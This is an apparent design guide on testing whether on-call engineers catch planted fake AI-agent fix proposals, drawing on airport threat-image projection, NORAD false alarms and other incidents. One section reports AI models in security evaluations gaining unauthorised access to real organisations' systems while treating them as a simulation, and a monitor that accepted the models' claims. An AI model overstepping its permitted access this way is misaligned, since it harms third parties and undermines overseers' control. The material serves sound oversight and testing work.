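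A US patent filed in 1998, *Threat image projection system*, sets out the steps for testing baggage screeners with images of fictional weapons. An administrator chooses how often the weapons appear and what share of them are bombs, guns or knives. Only users with the highest of four access levels can change these settings, which limits misuse. When a test is due, the software picks a weapon from its library and checks that it fits in the bag, because a large weapon in a small purse would reveal the test. If it doesn't fit, the software cancels the test and tells the screener, who may have glimpsed part of the weapon.

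If the weapon fits, the software draws it over the bag, and the screener has a few seconds (the patent suggests six) to press a "threat" button. Pressing it brings up a message that the screener has found a simulated threat. If the time runs out, a message reports the miss. An early version also stopped the conveyor belt after a miss and displayed "You have not identified a fictional threat", according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

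The screener then has to look at the bag again, because a bag with a fictional gun may also contain a real knife. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version in force in January 2020, makes this easier by requiring that the message not cover the image of the bag. The fictional weapon stays visible beside the message, so the screener can see what was fake. The message remains until the screener clears it.

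The European rules also require a message when a screener reports a threat that the software did *not* project. The screener gets an answer either way, so silence means the software has failed. The shop can copy this by having the console reply to every decision, for example with "4822 was a real proposal, and the executor has started it". An engineer who gets no reply then knows to call someone.

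TIP can also show an entire invented bag, which works only where screeners can't see the real bags going into the machine. Proposal 4821 is more like the invented bag. When the proposal disappears, nothing real remains on the screen for the engineer to inspect, so the message has to direct them to the real incident.

### How realistic the images are

TIP is a fair test only if screeners look for weapons rather than signs of a fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger measured how often the images look wrong. They first interviewed nine screeners. Five said that the software sometimes placed a weapon badly, for instance so that it seemed to pass through another object. Four said that some images were implausible, such as those with a weapon where no terrorist would hide it.

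Another 51 screeners, all from one European airport, rated 600 images from the airport's machines on seven-point scales. At least 12 screeners rated each image. The researchers included extra images that screeners had missed at work and corrected the results for their overrepresentation. Based on the ratings, 24% of the images had a badly placed or badly aligned weapon, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these problems. That last figure was 65% when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag.

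These screeners knew that every image was a test. They also had an hour's introduction to the visual faults and could press a button to outline the weapon. The 34% therefore doesn't show how often screeners recognise a test during their normal work.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), comes closer. In a simulated screening task, 83 other screeners searched the bags with and without the weapons. They found badly aligned weapons more easily, but the researchers estimate that fixing the alignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Unrealistically simple bags had a larger effect, and the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower without them.

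An imperfect fake can therefore still measure attention, though it may overstate how attentive the approver is. A convincing fake is a better test, but it makes telling the approver more important, because people who believe a threat is real will act on it.

### Atlanta, 19 April 2006

On the afternoon of 19 April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport saw what looked like a bomb in an X-ray image. Baseline magazine gives the time as 1:15, while Fox News' *suspicious package forces shut down at atlanta airport* quotes an airport spokeswoman as saying just before 2. The bomb was a TIP image. The screener pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but according to AviationPros, the message "This is a test" did not appear.

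She called her supervisor, and they searched every bag on the conveyor belt by hand. They found nothing like the object on the screen, according to a CNN report that MSmith quotes in *Atlanta Hartsfield "suspicious package"*. Someone might already have carried the bomb into the terminal, so the airport's federal security director grounded flights and called in the police bomb squad.

The checkpoints stayed closed for two hours while staff searched for a device that didn't exist. By the time they reopened, no plane had left for more than an hour and all arrivals were running at least 90 minutes late. The closure affected at least 120 flights. Delta Air Lines, then in bankruptcy protection, told the TSA that it had lost more than $1.3 million and that over 7,000 of its customers had been affected, according to AviationPros' *Delta* (2006).

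Kip Hawley, the TSA's director, reviewed a recording of the images and concluded that the software had failed to display the message announcing the test. He also said the staff had followed every procedure. The TSA told Baseline that it didn't yet know why the message hadn't appeared.

The test image itself could not hurt anyone, and all of the harm came from the missing message. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, argues that the system "was not designed to fail well", since a fault in one X-ray machine closed a whole airport. Schneier would put separate checkpoints at the gates so that a false alarm stops only a few flights. A cheaper remedy would be a second way to find out about a test. If the supervisor could have phoned someone with a separate record of the projected images, the search might have ended at the conveyor belt.

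Training images had already caused false alarms at three other American airports in November 2004, emptying terminals at Miami, Dulles and Chicago's Midway, where about 500 passengers had to leave. The TSA first blamed the TIP software. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Screener Errors Triggered False Alarms, Evacuating Chicago's Midway Airport* (2004), it then found that staff had left old images of real weapons, saved for training, open on the machines at a shift change. The next screener thought the weapons were in passengers' bags.

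Screeners at Dulles knew the gun might be a test but couldn't tell, and the terminal closed for about an hour, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Airport Terminal Evacuated in Virginia* (2004). SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) reports that, after the Midway evacuation, the TSA sent the staff who had left the images open to remedial training and looked for ways to improve the software. Changing the software protects better than retraining, because people forget things at the end of a shift. The shop's software should withdraw any fake proposal before the next engineer takes over.

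### An action for every outcome

A fake proposal can end in more ways than an airport image, because an engineer can also ask a colleague about it, mention it in chat or ignore it. This diagram shows the states that proposal 4821 can pass through:

```
REGISTERED
    two minutes later, if the moment is suitable  -> ON SCREEN
    otherwise                                     -> CLOSED

ON SCREEN
    approver accepts or rejects it                -> TELLING
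    any other event in the table below            -> WITHDRAWN

WITHDRAWN (nobody can open or approve it)
    someone may have seen it                      -> TELLING
    nobody can have seen it                       -> CLOSED

TELLING (message on the approver's screen)
    everyone affected confirms                    -> CLOSED
    someone hasn't confirmed after 15 seconds     -> PHONING

PHONING (the observer calls that person)
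    everyone affected confirms                    -> CLOSED
    no answer after 30 seconds                    -> the incident
        lead finds the person; stay in PHONING
```

The table gives the action for each event. The time limits are suggestions that the shop should adjust after rehearsals.

| Event | What the shop does | Who is told, how and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| The approver accepts the fix | Records the decision and passes nothing to the executor | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds |
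| The approver rejects it | Records the decision and the one-line reason | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds of giving the reason |
| The approver asks a colleague | Withdraws the fix and cancels any page to the colleague | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds; the colleague, by phone, within 30 |
| Someone discusses it in chat | Withdraws the fix | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds; everyone in the chat, in a post from the observer, within 30 |
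| The approver opens it but hasn't decided after two minutes | Withdraws the fix and records "no decision" | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds |
| Nobody opens it before it expires | Withdraws the fix and records "not opened" | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds, if the title or a notification was visible |
| A real proposal arrives | Withdraws the fix before showing the real one | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds, with a link to the real proposal |
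| The incident gets worse or another begins | Withdraws the fix | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds and by phone within 15; the incident lead, by phone, within 30 |
| The approver's shift is about to end | Withdraws the fix before the handover | The approver, on the console, within 2 seconds; the next engineer, from the observer, before taking over |

The phone call is a backup for the console message, which can fail, as it did in Atlanta, so the two mustn't depend on the same software. The observer's screen should read the probe register directly and show whether each person has confirmed. If the screen loses contact with the console, the observer phones the approver without waiting to find out why. The phone shouldn't run over the shop's network, which might be part of the incident.

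The console asks engineers why they rejected a fix before it reveals the test, since an engineer who already knows that the fix was fake could easily come up with a better reason. It has to ask the same question about real proposals, or engineers could tell from the question that a fix was fake.

A withdrawn proposal must never disappear from the queue without notice. Proposals usually leave a queue because someone has dealt with them, so an engineer who glimpsed the title might assume that a colleague approved the switch. The patent's message about cancelled tests prevents similar confusion.

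The airport software counts a few seconds of silence as a miss. The shop shouldn't do this, because an engineer who is still reading after two minutes may be checking the replica's delay on another screen. Asking a colleague about a doubtful fix is also often the right thing to do. The shop should count the question as a catch only if it mentions the delay, and otherwise leave it out of the miss rate.

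If an engineer asks the observer whether 4821 is a test, the observer should say yes and end the test. A false answer would save one result, but the engineer would have no reason to believe the observer the next time, when the answer might matter much more.

If the approver presses Approve just as the software withdraws the fix, the approval service still stops the fix from running, and the approver sees the same message.

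### Telling the approver now or later

Delaying the message has an advantage, because engineers who find out immediately which proposals are fake also learn what fakes look like and can warn their colleagues. Airports have a milder version of this problem, and the European rules call for a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same invented bag twice within 12 months. The shop could show each of its ten engineers the same twelve fakes over a year if they never compared notes, but it may need 120 different ones if everyone hears about each fake as soon as it appears. Keeping the fakes secret until the end of the month would avoid much of the work of writing the extra ones.

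During an incident, however, a delay leaves the engineer with a false belief about a live system. An engineer who approved the switch expects database waiting times to fall. When they don't, the engineer may rule out the database as the cause, or start investigating a replica that checkout isn't using. The shop would also have to tell further lies, because the console normally reports whether an approved fix has worked. It would have to report a false success, or report a failure that the engineer would then try to explain.

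An engineer who rejected the switch is less badly misled, but may still think the AI agent recommended it and trust the agent's next proposal less. Delay in telling the approver can do harm on a quiet afternoon too, because someone who believes the shop has just removed twenty of its forty checkout servers might rush to add more before the evening.

If a missing message left someone misinformed and held up the repair for two hours, as long as Atlanta's checkpoints were closed, the delay could cost $15,000 at the shop's limit of $125 a minute. That is thirty times the $500 budget for a test. If the observer phones after 15 seconds and gets through within another 30, the cost stays below $100.

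The shop should therefore tell approvers immediately whenever it uses the live queue. It can save delayed messages for the copied console.

In the live queue, the engineer needs to know immediately that the proposal was fake and that nothing ran. The result, including any clue the engineer should have noticed, can wait until the incident is over. Screeners get useful feedback by finding out straight away whether they passed, but news of a mistake could distract an engineer who still has an outage to repair.

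### What the message should contain

Suppose a real proposal to roll back checkout arrives just as the engineer approves the fake. The console could display this:

> Proposal 4821 was a planned test. Nothing has run. Checkout is still using its main database and should not move to orders-replica-2, which is 40 minutes behind. The slowdown is real. Checkout is waiting for database connections, and this began after today's deployment. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Proposal 4822 is real and needs your review. It would return checkout to the previous version.

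This message takes about 20 seconds to read. It separates what was false from what is still true, because the fake used a real graph that the engineer might otherwise dismiss too. It also says that the cause is unconfirmed. If it stated as fact that the deployment was the cause and this turned out to be wrong, the shop would have replaced one false belief with another. Once engineers have confirmed the cause, the message should state it.

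The last paragraph includes the words "needs your review" because an engineer who has just learned that one proposal was fake and the next is real may approve the real one without reading it, and real proposals can be wrong too. The message stays until the engineer presses a button labeled "Understood, open 4822", and it shouldn't cover the incident's graphs.

The author can write the first paragraph in advance, but the console has to fill in the rest when it displays the message. By then, a colleague may already have approved 4822, or the slowdown may have ended. If the console can't read the current queue, it should display a notice of the failure and a request that the engineer check with the incident lead.

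On the phone, the observer can be briefer: "4821 was a test, and nothing has run. Leave the database where it is. The real proposal is 4822. What will you do next?" Asking what the engineer will do next is more useful than asking "Do you understand?", because a tired engineer may say "yes" while still planning to switch the database.

If the fake has reached the incident chat, the observer could post this:

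> Proposal 4821, to move checkout to orders-replica-2, was a planned test. Please don't act on it. The checkout slowdown is real, and we're still looking for the cause.

The observer should post the disclosure at the bottom of the chat, where people are reading. They should also post it as a reply to every message that repeats the fake fix's advice, because someone who joins the incident ten minutes later will probably start with the older messages.

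These messages should include "nothing has run" only if the executor's log is available and shows no command for 4821. Otherwise, the console should display "This was a test, and we are checking whether anything ran", and the observer should treat the proposal as an escape until someone has checked production.

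## How a planted fix can escape into production

If no check caught proposal 4821, the executor might run it and move checkout to the delayed replica. Engineers will probably think of this escape first, and the shop has already done a lot to prevent it. But a fake fix can also escape without the executor. Someone may carry it out by hand, colleagues may act on the claims in it, other software may pick it up, or an AI agent may store it in memory and propose it again weeks later.

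### When someone or something runs the fix

The executor could run proposal 4821 only if the checks failed and something supplied the missing command. This escape would be easy to recognise because the executor's log would contain a command for that proposal.

A switch made by hand is harder to trace. If an engineer writes the command from memory, the database logs the change under that engineer's name with no proposal number, so whoever investigates might never connect it with the test. The switch may also happen after the test has ended, when nobody is watching for it. An engineer who glimpsed proposal 4821 on Tuesday and missed the message about it might try the replica when checkout slows down again on Friday.

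### When colleagues or software believe it

Colleagues can do harm without touching the database. For example, a database engineer might read over the approver's shoulder that checkout is waiting for its database, and ask everyone to stop deploying until the database is healthy. Rolling back checkout is a deployment, so this freeze blocks the real fix. If the confusion takes ten minutes to clear up, the slowdown lasts ten minutes longer for customers, and the executor's log doesn't show why.

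The deployment freeze may continue after the observer reveals that 4821 was a test, because the statement about the database is true and the engineer can't tell from the reveal whether the freeze was a good idea. The observer therefore has to ask people what they have already done because of the fake, as well as tell them to ignore it.

Ordinary software can cause the same freeze. Many companies have release tools that hold back deployments to a service while another change to it is open. If 4821 appears in the change records, such a tool could block the rollback even if nobody believed the fake fix was real.

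According to AWS, its customers have been able since September 2026 to have an AI agent start work when a connected tool, such as a ticketing system, sends a message about a new event. A ticket that mentions the planted replica switch could start such an agent with no person involved, and the agent might then propose the switch itself. Customers can filter which events start an agent, but a filter could recognise planted fixes only if they were marked, so it's safer to keep them out of the ticketing system.

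### NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet nuclear attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Parts of the US military spent several minutes responding as if the attack were real.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a test attack scenario had appeared on the live warning display. The staff couldn't immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid. The system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. At the Pentagon's command centre, an officer called an emergency conference to assess the threat.

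Officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to find contradictions after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the warning satellites showed no launches. Less than six minutes after the first alert, the conference concluded that the attack was not real.

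The Air Force Historical Foundation gives different times, saying that the test data went out for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident there was no attack. The two accounts may measure from different starting or ending points.

The false warning still caused ten fighter planes and the president's airborne command post to take off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that the nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of alert.

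Robert Gates, later defense secretary, told a more dramatic story in his 1996 memoir. He wrote that a call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 250 missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and Brown's memo mentions neither the calls nor 2,200 missiles.

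NORAD's scenario was fairly easy to discount because every working sensor contradicted it. The shop's fake is harder to discount this way because it uses a real graph. A colleague who checks the dashboard will find that checkout really is waiting for its database.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says the scenario was part of software that was testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain why it moved to the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that the tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

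NORAD had to prevent a repeat without knowing the cause, and it could do so by moving the tests elsewhere. It first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. It then built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The facility had computers equivalent to the live ones, so programmers could develop software and test it under heavy load without touching the warning system. The shop's copied console offers the same protection, provided it stays disconnected.

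Seven months after the first incident, NORAD had another false alarm that is directly relevant to display records. NORAD regularly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts missile warnings with the number of missiles set to zero. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty component replaced the zeros with other digits, so the messages reported a mass attack. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

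A display record with an empty command field has a similar weakness, because a fault could fill the field. According to GAO, NORAD stopped using blank warnings and switched to standard communications test messages, which have a different format. The shop can't make its fakes look different to approvers, but it can use a different format for the stored records, which approvers don't see. A fake's stored record could omit the command field, so a faulty program would have no field to fill.

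### When an AI agent remembers the fix

An AI operations agent can reuse a fake fix long after the test. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* says that Azure SRE Agent keeps notes on its sessions, including the symptoms, the root cause and the "steps that worked", and suggests those steps when similar symptoms appear. It looks for finished conversations about every 30 minutes, writes the notes automatically and uses them whether or not anyone reviews them. Microsoft says engineers can also ask the agent to turn a successful repair into a written guide, which it finds and follows automatically next time.

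The shop's own tool plants 4821, a fake database switch, so the agent has no record of proposing it. But suppose the approver discusses the slowdown with the agent and mentions each decision. The approver accepts the switch at 7:20 and the real rollback at 7:22, and checkout recovers at 7:25. The conversation now includes an approved switch followed by a recovery, so the agent could easily conclude that the switch helped.

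When checkout next slows down, the agent may itself propose the switch. Because this is a real proposal, it isn't in the probe register, and it has a working command that the proposal service signs as usual. The checks that would have stopped 4821 therefore let it through. Only the approver can stop it, but the shop's approvers have already missed this fault once, and in Autonomous mode there may be no approver.

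AWS's agent learns in a similar way. AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories* describes a program that runs once a day when there are recent investigations to analyse. For each alarm, it records the causes of past incidents, which the agent reads before diagnosing that alarm again. AWS deletes entries that go two weeks without an update, but a recurring alarm could prevent a mistaken entry from being deleted. AWS says the agent also studies past investigations to write better mitigation plans.

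A planted fix can also reach the agent through company documents. AWS's *Document history* lists a template, added in November 2026, that copies pages from Confluence, a program for shared documents, into the agent's memory. If someone writes up the incident and describes 4821 without making clear that it was fake, the agent may learn about the switch from that write-up.

Correcting the agent can also cause problems. Since September 2026, AWS's agent has stored lessons from customers' feedback on past investigations. An engineer who doesn't know that 4821 was fake might report it as the agent's error, and the agent would then store a false lesson.

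Some of these products check what they learn. AWS's *Learned Skills* explains that the agent tests learned patterns against the customer's live systems where it has access, and leaves out those it disproves. These tests might not catch the replica switch. A quick check would confirm that the replica exists and that checkout has been waiting for its database, but the agent would have to look at the replica's delay to find the problem.

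People can also correct an agent's memory. AWS keeps earlier versions of each memory and lets customers switch one off. Since March 2026, PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers, has let customers view, edit or redact what its agent remembers, according to *SRE Agent Memory API now Generally Available* (2026). But to correct the memory, the shop would need to know the fake is in it. Microsoft's agent produces these notes by default after each conversation or investigation, according to *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent*, so there may be hundreds to search. The vendors' documentation gives no figures for how often an agent stores or repeats a mistake. The shop could measure this by running fakes through a copy of the agent and then recreating the same symptoms.

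### Real fixes mistaken for tests

Once engineers know that the queue contains fakes, they can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real proposal as a test.

Suppose the AI agent proposes the replica switch as a real fix, and the engineer notices the delay and assumes the proposal is a test. The engineer may then reject it without reporting the agent's mistake. It would be worse if the engineer approved it out of curiosity, believing that tests can't run, because the executor would then move checkout to the replica.

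A real fix can also be blocked by mistake. An engineer might reject the real rollback because its timing seemed suspiciously convenient. If someone entered the rollback's number, 4822, in the probe register instead of the planted fix's number, 4821, the approval service would block the rollback and notify the approver that it was only a test.

The planting tool should therefore enter the numbers itself. The approval service should also look for contradictions before it announces a test. A fake never has a command signed by the proposal service, so something is wrong if a proposal in the register has one. The approval service should then hold the proposal and call the observer.

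Frequent false alarms can make people careless about real ones. After the NORAD incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. An engineer who sees one fake a month among eighty real proposals has little reason to assume any given one is fake. But engineers may judge by how bad a proposal looks, and if the agent makes few obvious mistakes, most of the obviously bad proposals could be fakes.

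### Anthropic's simulated exercises

In 2026, AI models made this opposite mistake when they treated real computer systems as part of an exercise. Before Anthropic releases its Claude models, it tests how well they can break into computer systems by having them attack invented companies inside a closed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models reached real companies instead.

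Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the internet connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, and neither company knew. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise, and they gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations. In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website. A made-up server name in a planted fix can match a real server in the same way.

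The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing its records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity exercises the same day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

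That first review covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and that the search missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering files for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

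All four failures happened in exercises built by the same partner, so they weren't independent. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now requires its partners to check that the environment is closed before every evaluation. Raftari argues that someone also has to verify the boundary while the agent is running. The shop has the same problem with its spare executor, which could acquire production credentials at any time.

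Raftari also points out that an audit's credibility is limited by what it covers. If the shop finds no trace of its fakes in the executor's log, it still doesn't know whether anyone switched a database by hand or whether an agent has a fake in its memory.

In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems mainly because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after a closer look, it had partly revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. New monitoring software that Anthropic tried on the records missed one of the incidents because it accepted the model's written claims that the environment was simulated. Human reviewers made a related mistake in another part of Anthropic's work, dismissing some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

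Engineers, like language models, can explain away evidence once they believe that something is a test. Anthropic now wants its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. The shop's notice to approvers should likewise ask them to treat every proposal as real. Promising that fake fixes can't run would encourage them to approve any fix that looks fake.

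### How many escapes to expect in a year

A rough estimate can help an organisation decide which escapes to work on first. Consider a company larger than the shop, with seventeen on-call engineers who each see about one fake a month, or 200 a year in total. Suppose the executor runs one fake in 100,000, someone carries out one in 2,000 by hand, and colleagues wrongly act on one in 500. These rates are invented. Multiplying each by 200 gives the expected number of escapes a year:

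- executor: 200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002
- by hand: 200 × 1/2,000 = 0.1
- colleagues: 200 × 1/500 = 0.4

The total is about 0.5 escapes a year. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 40%.

Colleagues account for 80% of escapes. Cutting their mistakes by 1% would prevent 0.004 escapes a year, twice as many as making the executor perfect. If all escapes were equally bad, the company should therefore focus on who can see a fake and how quickly the observer reaches those people.

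They aren't equally bad, though. Suppose it costs $40,000 to untangle the orders after a database switch, whether the executor or a person made it. A mistaken deployment freeze that lasts ten minutes costs $1,250 at the shop's limit of $125 a minute. The order then changes:

| Escape | Expected per year | Cost of each | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor runs the fix | 0.002 | $40,000 | $80 |
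| Someone carries it out by hand | 0.1 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Colleagues wrongly act on it | 0.4 | $1,250 | $500 |

The company should now put most of its effort into preventing switches by hand. It can help prevent them by making the fake fix's text safe to paste and by telling everyone who saw the fix that it was fake. If these measures cost $2,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of such switches, they save $3,000. Spending the same $2,000 on another check in front of the executor would save at most $80.

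The ranking changes again if the company plants fakes during worse incidents. At $5,000 a minute, the same ten-minute freeze costs $50,000, and colleagues' mistakes cost $20,000 a year. Those mistakes become the most expensive risk once each one costs more than $10,000. A mistake reaches that cost after 80 minutes at $125 a minute, but after only two minutes at $5,000. Limiting tests to cheap incidents is therefore one of the company's best protections against this kind of escape.

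The executor adds much more risk if its checks can all fail together. Suppose the fakes contain working commands, and once in ten years an update removes the flag that every check relies on. If nobody notices for 30 days, the company plants about 16 fakes before the fault is found. If approvers accept one in ten, there is about an 80% chance that the executor runs at least one. This adds 0.08 escapes a year, forty times the original estimate for the executor, at a cost of about $3,300. Leaving commands out of the fakes avoids nearly all of this risk, so the low original estimate for the executor is a reason to keep the inert design rather than relax it.

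The three rates also leave out the AI agent's memory, where one leak can cause several escapes. If one fake in 1,000 gets into the memory and the agent proposes it five more times, the company can expect one such proposal a year:

200 × 1/1,000 × 5 = 1

If approvers miss one in ten, this causes 0.1 database switches a year, as many as people make by hand. If the agent runs in Autonomous mode, it causes one a year, with an expected cost of $40,000, far more than all the other escapes combined. A company whose agent can act without approval should therefore deal with the memory first.

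Checking these guesses against experience would take years. After a year of 200 fakes with no mistaken response by colleagues, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), more than seven times the assumed one in 500. Confirming the assumed rate would take about 1,500 fakes without a mistake, or seven and a half years at 200 a year. It would take 30 years for switches by hand and about 1,500 years for the executor, so the company has to test the executor's checks directly.

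## Testing the barrier, restricting who can plant, and responding to an escape

Before an escape happens, the shop has to test whether its executor would run a fake, which it does by sending a harmless marker action through the pipeline. A marker action is a command that only writes a line such as "marker 12 ran" to a log. The shop enters the marker in the probe register as a fake, approves it from a test account and reads the log. If the line is there, a working command in a fake would have run too.

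### Checks to pass before the first fake

An empty log is reassuring only if a marker can write to it. The shop should therefore first process one marker as a real proposal, with both signatures, and confirm that the line appears in the log. Medical trials that find no side effects raise the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. Writing to the log should also require production credentials. Otherwise, a marker that reached the spare executor could write to it and look like an escape.

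The shop then sends markers registered as fakes, which carry a command but no signature from the proposal service. It sends some with every safeguard working and the rest with one safeguard broken at a time:

| What the shop breaks | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The approval service finds the marker in the register and stops it |
| The register is offline, and the signed copy is too old | The approval service holds the marker |
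| The register comes back from an empty backup | The approval service notices that the permanent dummy entry is missing and holds the marker |
| The marker's register entry is missing | The approval service refuses the marker because the proposal service hasn't signed its command |
| The approval service signs everything | The executor refuses the marker because it lacks the proposal service's signature |
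| The spare executor accepts everything | The log rejects the line because the spare has no production credentials |
| The console doesn't display the message about the test | The observer phones within 15 seconds |

The trials with a broken safeguard are essential. When everything works, the approval service stops every marker before it reaches the executor, so even 10,000 successful trials would not test the executor's check.

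The shop should test broken safeguards, such as an approval service that signs everything, on a copy of the pipeline with the same software and settings, because in the live pipeline that service would also sign real fixes. It should use the live pipeline only for trials with every safeguard working. Someone also has to check afterwards that nothing done on the copy has changed the live settings. European Union rules on covert security tests of financial firms list incomplete restoration among the risks that organisers must assess.

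The switch that ends a test also needs testing. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, used a kill switch to turn off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. The tool itself had no effect on customers. The engineers followed the usual procedure and had used the switch in several earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), the resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it handles.

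The shop should therefore test its own switch on a fake nobody has opened, on one an approver is reading, and on one an approver has just accepted. Each time, it should confirm that real proposals in the same queue still work.

The shop has to repeat all these trials whenever it changes the pipeline, even if it changes only a software library, signing key or permission. It should also send a marker just before it plants each fake, and cancel the fake unless the approval service stops the marker. If only the executor stops the marker, one safeguard is already broken. In the earlier example of an update that removed the flag, a marker would have revealed the fault before the company planted any of its 16 unprotected fakes.

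### What successful trials prove

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is known as the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the larger company with seventeen engineers, which plants 200 fakes a year, the worst case is that approvers accept all 200. If each trial takes ten seconds, the figures are:

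| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Escapes a year still possible with 200 approved fakes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 3.5 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 5 weeks |

After 3,000 trials, the company still can't rule out an escape every five years on average. At $40,000 per escape, that would cost $8,000 a year. Confirming the rate of one in 100,000 assumed earlier would take five weeks of continuous trials, and the company would have to start again after the next update. Trials are a useful addition to an inert design but can't replace it, because a fake that contains no command gives the executor nothing to run even when every check fails.

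The trials also aren't fully independent, because a rare faulty update can remove the flag for weeks. A company that runs all 3,000 trials on one afternoon will probably find nothing wrong, and its 0.1% limit applies only to the pipeline as it was that afternoon. Ten trials a day for 300 days would be much more likely to include a day when the flag was missing.

Treating the upper limit as a forecast would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious 95% limit may backfire when people use it in later decisions. For example, a company that budgets for 0.2 escapes through the executor might spend $8,000 a year preventing them and neglect switches by hand, which the earlier estimate put at $4,000 a year and which are probably the bigger problem.

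A best estimate would be lower than the limit, but it depends on what the company assumed before the trials. Two standard ways of assuming almost nothing give about 0.07 and 0.03 escapes a year after 3,000 successful trials. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using all available information, which for the shop includes how often its pipeline has lost data or skipped a check.

### Who can plant a fake

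Calling something a test must never exempt it from the ordinary checks. The security company Symantec used to issue digital certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Between 2009 and 2015, its staff issued test certificates for websites belonging to other organisations, including Google. Browsers would have trusted these certificates like any others.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* quotes Symantec's explanation that some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to request test certificates that nobody reviewed. Symantec also said that the employees who verified requests sometimes skipped steps when a colleague asked for a test certificate, and sometimes requested one themselves.

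At the shop, registering a proposal as a fake should only remove permissions. It stops the proposal from running, but it must not let anyone skip a check or a review. If an engineer writes "just a test" on a real database change, the pipeline should treat it like any other database change.

The shop should also divide the work so that nobody can plant a fake alone:

| Role | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
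| Author | Write a fake and its register entry | Approve or release it |
| Second engineer | Confirm that the fix is wrong and approve the fake for use | Edit it, or read the author's explanation before writing down an answer |
| Observer | Release an approved fake, withdraw it and stop the programme | Edit a fake |
| On-call approver | Accept or reject the proposal, or ask whether it is a test | Read the register |
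| Auditor | Read every entry and see who else has read it | Change an entry |

None of these roles should include permission to sign a command. A small team can have the second engineer act as observer, but the author still needs one other person.

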